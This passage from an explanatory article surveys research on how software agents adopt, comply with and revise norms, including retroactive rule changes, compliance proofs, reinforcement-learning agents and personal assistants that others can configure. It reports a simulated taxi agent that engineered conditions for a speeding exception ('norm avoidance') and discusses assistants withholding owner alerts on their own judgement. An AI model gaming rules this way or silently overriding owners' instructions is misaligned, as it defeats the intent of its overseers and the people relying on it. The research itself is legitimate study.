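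A version is complicated to work out because a change made late in its history may alter the beginning. King and colleagues start with a provisional history, use its changes to compute a new one, and repeat until the computation returns the same history it was given, which is called a fixed point. While computing a history, the model may leave out a change that would undermine itself. If several histories are consistent, the model compares them at the earliest point where they differ and selects the one that includes more changes.

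In the consistent history of the self-limiting parliament, the vote takes place but has no effect, so the parliament keeps its power. King and colleagues prove that at least one consistent history always exists, so an institution can never reach a point where its rules about change yield no outcome.

### The monarch's decree

In one case study, a monarch and a parliament can both change rules, including retroactively. The table shows what happens to someone who builds a fence.

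| Event | Version afterwards | Must the fence be white? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament requires anyone who builds a fence to paint it white | 1 | No fence yet |
| Somebody builds a fence | 1 | Yes |
| The monarch repeals the rule, with effect from the day parliament passed it | 2 | No |
| Parliament abolishes the monarch's power to repeal rules, with effect from the beginning | 3 | Yes |

The last vote does not mention fences, but in version 3 the monarch never had the power to repeal anything, so the decree has no effect. Parliament's rule was therefore in force when the fence went up, and the obligation to paint the fence returns.

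An owner who left the fence unpainted because of the decree now appears to have had a duty all along. Version 2 is still part of the model, so a court could see that the owner had no such duty under the rules of the time. The model does not determine whether anyone should punish the owner, because it treats an obligation as an ordinary fluent and does not check for violations.

### A retroactive tax

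Another case is based on a British dispute about people who live in the United Kingdom but belong to a partnership in Jersey. At first, residents owe tax at the start of each tax year whether their partnership is in the UK or Jersey. After a court challenge, the government retroactively exempts Jersey partnerships from the beginning. It then taxes them again, but for the past this applies only to people who already owed the money under the previous version. After the second tax year begins, the government tries to restore the original rule retroactively from the beginning.

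King and colleagues work out the last step for two institutions. In one, the government can change any rule at any date. In the other, a change counts only if it gives nobody a past obligation they did not have in the previous version. The conditions of a rule can therefore refer to what the change would do to the past. The table shows what a member of a Jersey partnership owes under each version.

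| Version | Rule in force | Tax for the first year | Tax for the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tax on partnerships in both places | Yes | Government changes the rule before then |
| 1 | Tax on UK partnerships only | No | Government changes the rule again before then |
| 2 | Tax on both, with protection for the past | No | Yes |
| 3, with no limit on changes | Original rule | Yes | Yes |
| 3, with the limit | No tax rule | No | No |

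With the limit, the government cannot restore the original rule, because that would create a debt for the first year. But the last change has two parts, a repeal and a replacement, and the model checks them separately. Repealing the current rule creates no debts, so the repeal succeeds even though the replacement fails. The institution then has no tax on partnerships, and even the debt for the second year disappears.

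A real government would presumably want the repeal of the old rule and the activation of the new one to succeed or fail together. A designer could arrange this with a rule that counts a single vote as both, but only if the combined result imposes no new debts retroactively.

King and colleagues take the limit from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits retroactive criminal offences. Their limit is stricter than the article because it also covers owing tax, which is not an offence. The case is a useful test of the model but not a guide to the law.

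The model also cannot fully represent constitutional bans on retroactive laws, such as the one in the US Constitution. A designer can leave out rules that permit retroactive changes, but cannot write a rule that stops a later lawmaker from adding them. King and colleagues suggest that such a ban would require a way to give some rules priority over others. They had not yet implemented the method, but thought answer set programming might be suitable.

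### Revising norms from observed behaviour

King's repair method needs a higher institution to define what is wrong with the rules. The designer can invent a trace before anyone signs the contract, so the method doesn't need any real behaviour. Other researchers instead revise norms based on what agents do.

In the framework of *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a program continuously monitors whether agents comply with the norms in force. It combines this with information about whether the system as a whole is meeting its objectives to decide whether and how to revise the norms. Both kinds of information are necessary. If drivers obey a speed limit and crashes continue, the limit may be too high or may address the wrong problem. If many drivers break it and nobody crashes, it may be unnecessary. Checking compliance alone would not reveal either problem unless a higher institution had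 a norm about it.

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) starts with recorded traces already sorted into good and bad. The task is to find an obligation or prohibition, with a condition and a deadline, that agents obey on every good trace and violate on every bad one. A norm that nobody can violate would be an empty repair that satisfies King's constraints, but it would fail here on the bad traces. However, somebody has to decide which traces are bad, whereas King's method uses the norms of the higher institution to determine this.

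These methods can propose a norm but do not by themselves give anyone the power to impose it. King and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents that design norms cannot put them into force without knowing how and when the law allows changes. A program that revises norms while agents are running would need a rule under which its decision counts as an amendment, or the old norm would still apply.

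## How an agent adapts its behaviour to new norms

When the parties amend the photograph contract, the agent on the provider's phone faces a rule that did not exist when it was programmed. It has to decide whether to follow the rule and, if so, choose actions that comply while pursuing its owner's goals. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, call the first task norm adoption and the second execution, and assign them to separate parts of the agent. Two other parts detect unexpected violations and decide how to respond to them.

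### Deciding whether to adopt a norm

Most research on adoption uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, goals it would like to achieve, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. It repeatedly takes in new events, looks up plans that respond to them, selects some, and carries out the next step.

Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, argue against using norms simply to filter out forbidden goals, because the agent would then obey every norm it could without weighing any of them. In their design, when a norm's condition becomes true, an event is added to the agent's queue. The agent may respond with a plan to comply or to evade the duty, for instance by leaving the country. It may also ignore a norm that conflicts with something else, as when an academic misses the weekly seminar because they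 are obliged to make a phone call.

Dignum and colleagues use "obligation" only for duties with a stated punishment. A self-interested agent weighs that punishment against what it would lose by complying, as in the deterrence condition. But a decent society also has a norm that people should meet their obligations, which is a reason to comply even when nobody is likely to notice a violation. Similarly, the written rule about confidential files influenced language models that faced no penalty.

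*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes an approach in which an agent compares the utility of the results of complying with a norm and of violating it, including the effects on its other goals. Even a small fine could then deter an agent if paying it would leave too little money for something important.

*Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes an agent that turns the norms it adopts into desires with strengths between 0 and 1. An obligation becomes a desire for something and a prohibition becomes an aversion to it, and the two strengths may not add up to more than 1. Suppose an agent's desire to share its location is 0.1 and its aversion is 0.6. If it adopts an obligation to share with a strength of 0.7, the desire rises to 0.7 and the aversion falls to 0.3. When norms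 conflict, the agent keeps the combination of norms and beliefs that fits together best.

The strength of a norm depends on how certain the agent is that the norm applies and how willing the agent is to comply. Criado and colleagues intend an egoistic agent to accept only norms that serve its goals, so its willingness is 1 for those norms and 0 for all others. But their formula takes a weighted average of certainty and willingness. With equal weights, a norm that certainly applies but serves no goal has a strength of 0.5, and the agent may still act on it. A designer could prevent this by multiplying certainty by willingness.

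### Why a new norm is more than a new goal

*Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) starts with an agent that has already decided to comply. The example is a rescue robot that can search a building room by room. It joins a team in which every robot must tell the others that it has surveyed a room before it moves to another. The robot's next team may have a different norm, so programmers should not build this one into the robot.

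The team could give the robot an extra goal of informing the others, but the robot might pursue that goal too late. The team could instead add a rule telling the robot to send a message when it is in a surveyed room, but its existing rule for exploring might move it out of the room first. Meneguzzi and Luck had already adapted BDI agents to new norms by removing some of their plans and creating others. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that this method had no formal definition, so nobody could prove how far the agents would comply.

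Some approaches add a layer that checks the agent's choices before it acts. The layer needs information only about which actions the agent can perform in each state, what those actions lead to, and which ones the agent would choose if there were no norms, so it works with many kinds of agent.

The norms are formulas of temporal logic, broken down into rules that a program can check one action at a time. Present-time rules restrict the current state, and step rules restrict the next one. With simplified names, the team's norm becomes:

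```
in_surveyed_room -> !leave
in_surveyed_room -> (waiting or report)
waiting -> next(!leave)
waiting -> next(waiting or report)
```

Here `leave` and `report` mean that the robot has just performed that action, and `waiting` is an internal marker in the program. The robot cannot leave while the marker is on, and the marker can turn off only when the robot reports.

Read literally, these rules can require the same report twice. If the robot reports and then picks up a tool, it is still in a surveyed room and its latest action is not a report, so the marker comes back on and the robot must report again before it leaves. The ringing alarm that kept restarting its own deadline had the same problem. A designer could fix this by limiting the first two rules to rooms that the robot has not yet reported.

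### Choosing the next action

In the 2015 version, the agent chooses each action as follows:

1. If any action it would have chosen anyway complies with the norms, it takes one of those.
2. Otherwise, it takes any other action that it can perform and that complies. This includes a special action, `wait`, which leaves the world unchanged but lets markers change.
3. If no action complies, it stops.

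Van Riemsdijk and colleagues proved that every action the agent takes under the first two steps complies, and that the agent never stops while a compliant action is available. Without norms, the agent behaves as it did before, at least until it would have finished its work, after which the second step lets it keep performing arbitrary actions. The designer could limit a finished agent to waiting, but the researchers left this out for simplicity.

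A new norm can take effect at the next action without anyone rewriting the agent's plans, because the program only has to check that action against a longer list of rules.

However, the second step does not rank the compliant actions, so a rescue robot whose goal is to leave a surveyed room may either send its report or wait forever. The 2013 version allowed the agent to add only actions that a norm called for, such as reporting. The later version dropped this restriction because an agent sometimes must take an action that no norm requires. For example, if the norms forbid its only action now but require it one step later, the agent must wait one step.

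### Weak and strong compliance

Suppose a care robot looks after a patient. The family requires it to leave the room immediately when they come in, and the physician requires it to hold a device immediately when asked. The family comes in just as the physician asks. The robot can perform only one action at a time, so it cannot comply with both norms, and it stops.

An agent complies weakly if all its actions other than stopping obey the norms. The care robot passes this test. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues consider the test too lenient because the robot neither left the room nor held the device, and both the family and the physician would say it broke their norm.

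Strong compliance requires every step of every possible run to obey the norms, including steps on which the agent stops. Runs are infinite, so halting does not exempt an agent from the norms. An agent may still wait if waiting breaks no norm. A robot that waits in the corridor because it may not enter a room is complying, whereas one that stops has no lawful actions left.

Stopping is also a poor response because it breaks both norms, whereas holding the device would break only the family's. But the mechanism provides no way to choose which norm to break, and neither paper specifies the part of the agent that would handle such cases.

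### When strong compliance is possible

The first theorem concerns norms before anybody has chosen an agent. Some agent can comply strongly with a set of norms if and only if the norms are satisfiable together with four constraints on execution:

- The agent has performed no action at the start.
- It performs at most one action at a time.
- It performs some action, possibly `wait`, at every later step.
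- Waiting does not change the world.

The constraints matter because norms can be logically consistent but impossible to carry out together. For example, "leave next" and "hold the device next" do not contradict each other as formulas, but an agent limited to one action at a time cannot do both.

The care robot's norms pass this test because they apply only in certain circumstances. A robot whose patient never has visitors could always obey both. Passing therefore shows only that some agent could comply with the norms in some surroundings. A failure is more useful to a designer, because it means no agent could comply and the norms need rewriting.

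By the second theorem, a particular agent with a lawful starting state complies strongly if and only if none of its possible runs reaches a state of conflict. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues identify three kinds of conflict, which the table illustrates with variations on the care robot.

| Conflict | What the norms require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | An action the agent cannot perform | The robot must leave, but the door is locked |
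| Prohibition | An action that another norm forbids | The family tells the robot to leave, and the physician forbids it |
| Obligation | Two different actions at once | The robot must leave and hold the device |

A state is in conflict only if there is no way to meet all the norms together. If the family allowed the robot either to leave or to help the physician, the robot could hold the device and satisfy everyone.

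### Norms that are safe for every agent

Checking all of an agent's possible runs may take a long time, so it helps to know which norms can never cause a conflict. The simplest safe set contains only prohibitions on the next action, such as "if the patient is asleep, do not vacuum next". Every agent complies strongly with any such set, because the agent can always wait and the norms cannot forbid waiting.

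Obligations to perform an action next are safe if the agent can perform the action whenever the norm requires it and no two obligations apply at the same time. The care robot's norms fail the second condition. They would be safe if the physician's norm applied only when the family had not just come in, and if the robot could always leave and hold the device when required. Restricting the physician's norm in this way would require someone to decide first that the family takes priority.

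Norms of the form "do this before that" are also safe, because the agent can put off the second action forever. A rescue robot with a broken radio could therefore stay in its first room indefinitely and still comply strongly. Preventing this would require a norm that the robot must eventually leave the room, but these rules cannot express such a norm.

Two sets of norms that are safe separately may conflict when combined. For example, an obligation for a robot to leave when a patient's family comes in is safe if the robot can always leave, and a ban on leaving while the patient is asleep is safe on its own. But if the family comes in while the patient is asleep, the robot cannot obey both. An agent that collects norms from several people therefore has to check them together.

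The results also depend on the assumption that waiting changes nothing. In the model, only the agent's own actions change the world, so no visitor can arrive while it waits. This assumption would fail for a car in the middle of a motorway, where other traffic makes waiting dangerous. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model will eventually need to include the agent's surroundings and other agents.

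### Conflicts the agent could have avoided

The mechanism checks only whether the next action complies, not what situation it leads to. Suppose the care robot is in the corridor, and the family and the physician are in the patient's room. Its norms now require it to leave next if it is in the room with the family, and to hold the device next if it is in the room and the physician has requested its help. Neither norm applies in the corridor, so the robot may enter. Once inside, it must do both as its next action, so it stops. It could have avoided the conflict by waiting in the corridor.

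The timing of required actions causes similar problems. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues considered a lazy strategy, which postpones these actions as long as possible, and a greedy strategy, which performs them as soon as possible. Both can fail when another order of actions would have worked.

Suppose the care robot has two steps to record a dose of medicine. A lazy robot fetches the physician's device first, and the physician then asks it to hold the device. It now has to record the dose and hold the device in the same step. A greedy robot would have avoided this by recording the dose first, but the greedy strategy can fail in other cases. A rescue robot might report a room as finished immediately, and its team might then forbid it to move any rubble there, including the rubble blocking its way out.

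The researchers left out lookahead because it takes more computing. The number of possible sequences grows as quickly as in a solver's search over traces. If the agent has few possible states, a designer could instead find the conflicts in advance and forbid any action that leads to one. The care robot would then be forbidden to enter the room while both the family and the physician needed it. But each new norm could create new conflicts, so the designer would have to repeat the search.

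### Learning norms by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) combines this with rules in temporal logic that an outside authority sets. The agent learns to pursue its goals while conforming to the rules "as much as possible".

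*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, describes a more recent system called π-NoCCHIO. During training, a program called the judge uses arguments supplied by different parties to decide after each action whether the agent has violated a norm. For example, a taxi company may argue that taxis are exempt from a ban on stopping in the road, while the police argue that the exemption does not apply when a free parking space is nearby.

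The agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and how many violations it will lead to. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then selects the one among them with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz illustrates this with a taxi whose customer is standing near a parking space in a street with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
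|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. If it used a single score, with 30 points deducted for each violation, it would stop in the road, because stopping would score 70 and driving on would score 60. Alcaraz keeps the estimates separate because a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty.

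Alcaraz tested the system with a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned a reward of 77 without breaking a norm. The highest reward possible without violations was 79.

In a second test, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking up its passenger, because a taxi running late in the evening was allowed to speed. It broke no norm, but it had deliberately created the conditions for the exception it used. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' mechanism would not prevent it either, because every individual action complies.

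To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz gave the agent further estimates, including whether its own actions would trigger an exception. In six small test cases, an agent that maximised reward behaved as intended in only one, while three versions of the new method did so in four, five and six cases respectively. Alcaraz designed the cases around the thesis's own definition of norm avoidance, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would in practice. The most successful version also requires the designer to label the states in which the agent achieves a goal.

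### What learning gains and loses

Learning can provide the foresight that the step-by-step mechanism lacks. A care robot trained with it would find that entering the room leads to a violation, and could learn to stay in the corridor. If it ended up in the room anyway, it would hold the device or leave, since either would break one norm, while stopping would break two. It could also learn from experience how likely an action is to fail, whereas van Riemsdijk and colleagues' mechanism assumes that each action has a single, known result.

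The greatest loss is that the agent can no longer accept a new norm immediately. Alcaraz explains that nobody can add a norm after training, because the agent has never learned how to comply with it. An operator can only switch on or off norms that were part of its training. In a third test, the taxi adapted when the speed limit was sometimes enforced despite an exception that normally applied. A rescue robot of this kind could therefore change teams only if its designers had anticipated both teams' norms.

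The agent is also no longer proven to choose a compliant action whenever one exists, because it relies on estimates, which may be wrong in situations it rarely met in training. Alcaraz says the system offers no formal guarantees about behaviour and leaves them to future work.

The settings can weaken compliance too. In the taxi tests, the agent discounted future violations by 1% per step, so a violation 60 steps away counted only 55% as much as an immediate one. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length, since the agent may otherwise give too little weight to violations that it cannot avoid later. An optional tolerance lets the agent accept some expected violations for more reward. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi took a forbidden short cut across the pavement.

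Finally, the learning agent has to break norms to learn about them. The taxi chose at least 10% of its training actions at random, which is harmless in a simulation but would be harmful in a patient's room. The agent of van Riemsdijk and colleagues doesn't need to break norms to learn them, but its guarantee is only as reliable as the description of what its actions do.

Designers can combine a checking program with a learning agent by having the program remove unlawful actions before the agent chooses among the rest. Neufeld and colleagues built a system of this kind. Alcaraz points out that the agent may still choose a lawful action that makes a later violation unavoidable. If no lawful action remains, the agent has to choose an unlawful one without having learned which would do least harm. A designer could also train the agent to estimate future violations, but those estimates would cover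 only the norms used in training. The checking program could enforce a new norm at once, but the agent would need more training to foresee the conflicts it creates.

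## Personal assistants whose norms other people can change

A rescue robot that can adapt to new norms gets them from the team it joins. For an assistant that helps one person in daily life, van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015) argue in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* that people around the owner, as well as the owner, should be able to add and change norms. They call an assistant that allows this a socially adaptive electronic partner.

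Supporting one person usually involves others. A smart home that monitors an elderly person has to alert relatives or caregivers, and a virtual coach has to fit in with a therapist's treatment. Developers build a few of these norms into their products as fixed reactions. The products therefore break norms that the developers left out, and follow the built-in ones even when this does no good.

The right norms depend on things that developers cannot know in advance, so adding more fixed rules would not solve the problem. A person with dementia gradually loses abilities, people join and leave a family's circle, and whether a place is safe depends on the neighbourhood and on who is there. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore want software to store its norms explicitly, so that authorised people can change them and the assistant can reason about them while it is running.

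### The false alarm

Their main example is geofencing, which uses GPS to detect when somebody leaves an area. Suppose Maria uses it to keep her young son Leo safe. The system then works with two norms:

- Leo should not leave the area.
- If Leo leaves the area, the system must notify Maria immediately.

In the notation used earlier, Leo's violation of `pro(leave(area, leo), never)` brings `obl(notify(maria), now)` into force. The prohibition applies to Leo, and the obligation applies to the software.

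One day Leo's other parent, David, comes home early and takes him shopping. A rigid system would alert Maria, who would worry for no reason. An assistant that knew the alert's purpose could conclude that Leo was safe with David and break the norm. In another case, someone is preparing a birthday surprise for Maria and doesn't want her to know where Leo is.

| Situation | Rigid system | Assistant that knows the purpose | What it would have to know |
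|---|---|---|---|
| Leo leaves alone | Alerts Maria | Alerts Maria | Where Leo is |
| David takes Leo shopping | Alerts Maria | Sends no alert, or explains that Leo is with David | That David is there, and that Maria trusts him with Leo |
| A relative takes Leo to buy Maria a present | Alerts Maria | Keeps the trip secret | That Leo is safe, who wants the secret kept and for how long |

These facts are hard to establish. David's phone may be moving along with Leo's, but Leo could be carrying both. If the parents are separated, Maria may want to know about exactly this kind of trip. She may also have other reasons for the fence, such as having to collect Leo at five o'clock.

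Failing to send a needed alert is also a worse mistake than sending an unnecessary one. It could delay the search for a lost child, while an unnecessary alert would make Maria anxious for a few minutes. The shopping trip is therefore a weak argument for letting an assistant break norms. The assistant could obey and tell Maria that Leo seems to have left with David, which would prevent most of the anxiety and let her check. The birthday is a stronger case because any message would spoil the surprise.

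### Who may add a norm

Under the proposal, only people with "appropriate rights" can change an assistant's norms, but van Riemsdijk and colleagues do not specify who grants those rights. A designer could express the rights as institutional powers. A message from Leo's grandmother would then add a norm only if she had the power to add one. The designer could also limit each power to a subject, so that a therapist could change norms about exercise but not about location. A policy like the one governing the photograph contract could forbid certain norms, no matter who tried to add them.

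Kayal, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2018), in *Socially adaptive electronic partners for improved support of children's values*, let the people concerned decide on the norms. Users of their app share "check-ins" that show where they are. For example, Bob can propose that Paula share her check-ins with him whenever she is at the park, and Paula can accept, reject it or decide later. Either can delete the agreement afterwards, and the app notifies the other. They tested the app with 34 children.

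Consent works well between friends, but less well when a norm is meant to keep the owner safe. A child who wanted to wander off could delete the fence first, though the notification would warn the parent. A person with advanced dementia may not understand a proposal. In such cases a parent or guardian needs the power to add a norm without the owner's agreement, and the owner's protection depends on the limits of that power.

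### Norms that ordinary people can change

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues group the unsolved problems under interaction with people, reasoning about norms, and ethics. Interaction is difficult partly because users have to understand the language they write norms in. A simpler language is easier to understand but can express less. In Kayal and colleagues' app, the conditions of an agreement can refer only to times and places, so Maria could not use the app to make an exception for trips with David.

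An assistant could also suggest norms based on what it observes. If David often took Leo shopping, the assistant might propose an exception for those trips. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues think an assistant might learn norms that make it more convenient to use, while people might have to specify those that affect safety. They doubt that reinforcement learning is suitable, because it needs so much trial and error.

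### When the assistant cannot comply

Before an assistant adopts a norm, it should work out whether it can comply and tell people how far it can guarantee that it will. Otherwise they may rely on protection they do not have. The assistant may be unable to guarantee compliance because the new norm conflicts with an existing one, because it lacks the means to comply, or because compliance depends on its owner's behaviour. The tests for strong compliance could sometimes reveal conflicts between norms in advance.

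Leo's assistant, for example, cannot guarantee that he will stay in the area. It can only promise to respond if he leaves, and if his phone's connection is unreliable, it cannot promise that Maria will hear immediately. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggest that an assistant that has no way to satisfy a norm ask its creator for a solution. Maria might then ask for a warning whenever the service loses contact with the phone.

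An assurance can also become outdated. The connection may be good when Maria adds the norm but fail when Leo visits a friend in another part of town. The assistant therefore has to keep checking what it can do and tell Maria when that changes.

### Acting before a violation

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues want the assistant to act as soon as it foresees a violation, because it then has more options. While Leo is walking towards the boundary, the assistant can remind him to turn back. An early warning also gives people time to do things the assistant cannot, such as fetching Leo.

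But Leo may have been about to turn back anyway. A warning to Maria would then be a false alarm, and it would reveal where Leo was even though he had broken no norm. It would be better to remind Leo first and warn Maria only if he kept going.

After a violation, the assistant still has to decide how quickly to involve other people. In *Engineers, see that we can share the right data*, van Riemsdijk imagines a patient who agrees with her family that she will take her medication at 6 p.m. and that the software will alert them if she doesn't. If she hasn't taken it by 6.01, the software could alert the family immediately or wait another half hour. Van Riemsdijk argues that the right response depends on the situation.

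The 2015 proposal would let people write norms about how to handle violations, so that everyone knows what to expect. The family could have the assistant remind the patient at 6.01 and alert the family at 6.30, with a shorter delay for a medicine that she must take on time.

### When support becomes surveillance

The more control other people have over an assistant, the more easily they can use it to watch its owner. *Location-based social media use in families* (2019) reports that location sharing is very beneficial in families but tends to give one person power over another, because it is not always equitable or mutual.

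Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that letting people change norms may create more opportunities for abuse. Their example of unethical use is a school that uses geofencing to find out whether a child is skipping classes. They want assistants to prevent uses that violate a higher moral norm, but admit that these limits depend heavily on context and are hard to define in advance. For example, a ban on sending alerts to schools would not stop a parent from forwarding one.

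Their main reply is that adaptable norms can protect privacy better than fixed ones. They cite Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of its social context. Van Riemsdijk's essay applies a similar idea to digital pills, which record when a patient takes them. Patients can share all of this data with their doctor or none of it. Van Riemsdijk would let patients who occasionally forget receive private reminders, and have the software share data only for those who forget constantly.

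A fence can also reveal less than a live map. Maria hears about Leo only when he leaves the area, whereas Kayal and colleagues describe Life360 as letting parents always see where their children are.

However, this reply doesn't address the data an assistant collects. The assistant has to track Leo continuously to enforce the fence, even if it never sends Maria an alert, and it has to track David as well to recognise the shopping trip. An assistant that makes better exceptions therefore needs more data about more people, and the company that runs it may be able to see that data. Processing the data on the family's own phones would reduce this risk.

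The essay also argues that users should decide how to share their data, which is hard to reconcile with giving other people the right to change an assistant's norms. An adult owner could decide who gets that right, but a young child could not.

### Can people rely on an assistant that breaks norms?

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues want assistants to break a norm when doing so serves a more important value. After an accident, for example, an assistant's owner could die if it strictly obeyed its norms, so it might release the owner's medical data to somebody who could help, even if that person had no medical certificate.

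But discretion makes a norm less useful to the people who rely on it. If a rigid fence is working properly, Maria can infer from the absence of an alert that Leo is in the area. She cannot infer this with a flexible fence, because the assistant may have withheld an alert after deciding that his trip was safe.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues recognise a similar problem with learning. They quote Tambe and colleagues, who had deployed assistants in offices and warned that users might find it disconcerting if an assistant did not behave the same way every day, even if its behaviour had improved. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues respond that an assistant should be transparent. It should explain its decisions and let people tell it how to handle a violation or choose from options it offers.

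Instructions given in advance are more useful than an explanation afterwards, which comes too late for a parent who was relying on an alert. Maria could allow the assistant to skip the alert when Leo is with David, but require an alert whenever the assistant is unsure. With enough such instructions, the assistant would behave much like one with a long list of fixed rules, except that Maria could change the instructions herself. It would need its own judgement only in situations nobody had foreseen, where its behaviour is hardest to predict.

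### What the CoreSAEP project built

Van Riemsdijk developed the proposal further in the CoreSAEP project. According to the University of Twente's *Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, the Dutch funding agency NWO awarded the grant in 2014, but the project ran from 2017 to 2022. It aimed to make the software reliable, with guarantees about its behaviour, and resilient, with the flexibility to handle unforeseen circumstances. TU Delft's *current projects* describes reasoning techniques for determining how far an assistant can guarantee compliance, and what it should do when it cannot or should not comply.

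One method from the project derives norms from the owner's values. In *What should I do?*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018) give each action a number for how much it promotes or harms a value such as health. Circumstances can raise or lower that number. An action is obligatory if the total is positive, forbidden if it is negative, and permitted if it is zero.

Suppose carrying an umbrella scores −1 for the health of a man with a bad back, and rain adds 3 to that score. He should leave the umbrella at home on a dry day, when the total is −1, but take it in the rain, when the total is 2. Because rain changes what he should do, the method adds a separate norm for rain, and this more specific norm overrides the general one.

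The method assumes that one scale can measure effects on very different values, and it does not yet consider how important each value is to the owner. It also cannot derive norms that the owner owes to other people. As Tielman and colleagues explain, it can represent sending a text but not who receives it. So it could not distinguish telling Maria where Leo is from telling his school.

*Enabling Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (Kola, 2022), a doctoral thesis, deals with how an assistant can understand the people around its owner. The assistant first records social facts, such as who is present and their relationship to the owner. It then interprets the situation, for example as involving duty or conflict, and finally predicts how the owner will behave and which values are at stake.

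Kola illustrates the approach with a hypothetical assistant that helps its owner choose between overlapping meetings. Facts about the people involved predicted a meeting's priority better than simple baselines did, and psychological descriptions of the situation predicted it better still. Leo's assistant would need similar abilities to understand what David's presence means. Both works help an assistant understand its owner's choices, but neither lets other people add norms.

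### Taking norms from several people in 2026

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, an assistant that accepts norms from all its users. People talk to it in Microsoft Teams about what they like, and tell it in simple English what it may pass on. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot checks Karli's norms before it answers. Users can change their norms at any time, but only for information about themselves. This makes clear who has the right to set a norm, but it prevents one user from setting a norm for another.

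SocialBot shares nothing about a person without that person's permission. When someone's instructions conflict, it uses the following rules:

- A new permission makes an exception to an earlier ban that is at least as broad.
- A new ban cancels any earlier permission that it fully covers.
- If a ban is narrower than a permission, or the two only partly overlap, the ban wins wherever both apply, regardless of which came first.

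In one test, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot replies that it can't say. The instructions overlap only partly, because the ban covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates, while the permission covers only juice but applies to everybody. Plato may have meant the permission to include Socrates, but wrongly withholding a preference does less harm than wrongly revealing one.

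SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers wrote both the dialogues and the expected answers, so the test shows that the program applies their rules correctly, but not that real users would agree with its interpretations.

SocialBot's replies can also reveal that it is withholding information, because it says "Sorry I can't say" in that case and "I don't know" when it has none. Socrates therefore learns that Plato has a preference he is not supposed to hear about. If Maria asked where Leo was and was told "Sorry I can't say", she might well suspect a surprise.

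SocialBot also treats every obligation as a permission. If Karli says it must share her health conditions with her children, it may answer their questions but will not contact them. It therefore could not carry out the norm that requires an alert when Leo leaves the area.

SocialBot is a research prototype. It shows that software can take norms from several people, but it is not evidence that commercial assistants let anyone other than the owner and the provider set them. Olson and colleagues also acknowledge that SocialBot can follow only one person's norms when it plans an action, so it could not weigh Maria's wish to know where Leo is against someone else's wish to surprise her.

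## Conflicts between an assistant's owner and other people

Many of a personal assistant's choices affect several people. *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a program that decides whether a phone should ring. Alice is in a meeting with her coworkers Charlie and Dave when her friend Bob, who has had a car accident, calls for help. Alice has a commitment to answer her friends' calls and another to keep her phone quiet in meetings, so the program has to break one of them.

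### What each person has at stake

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives each person a payoff between −1 and 1. The table applies the paper's numbers to an urgent call from a friend during a meeting.

| Person | Phone rings and Alice answers | Phone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bob | 1 | −1 |
| Charlie | −1 | 1 |
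| Dave | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 |

If everyone counts equally, the phone should stay silent, even though Bob needs help. If Dave had skipped the meeting, the total payoffs would be 1 for ringing and −0.5 for silence, so the phone should ring. It should also ring if the coworkers count as a single group with one average payoff.

The paper doesn't make clear how it combines payoffs into an overall score. It describes the score as an average over everyone affected, but some reported scores are above 2 and nobody can receive more than 1, so the program must add payoffs together in some way.

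### Choosing by the values people hold

Alice's phone would need a source for such numbers. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, asked people how much they cared about friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. They wanted to improve their location-sharing app. When two agreements conflicted, the app followed the newer one.

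In one scenario, Paul asks his eight-year-old daughter Mary to share her location with him when she is at the park. He also asks her not to share it with him between 3 and 5 p.m., because he will be in a meeting. If Mary reaches the park at 4 p.m., the app cannot follow both requests.

Each user divides a pie chart among the five values, once for family life in general and once for each agreement, to show how far family life or that agreement supports each value. For every value, the method favours the agreement whose share is closer to the general share. The last row below shows the second agreement's distance from the general share minus the first's, so a positive number favours the first agreement.

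| | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First agreement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
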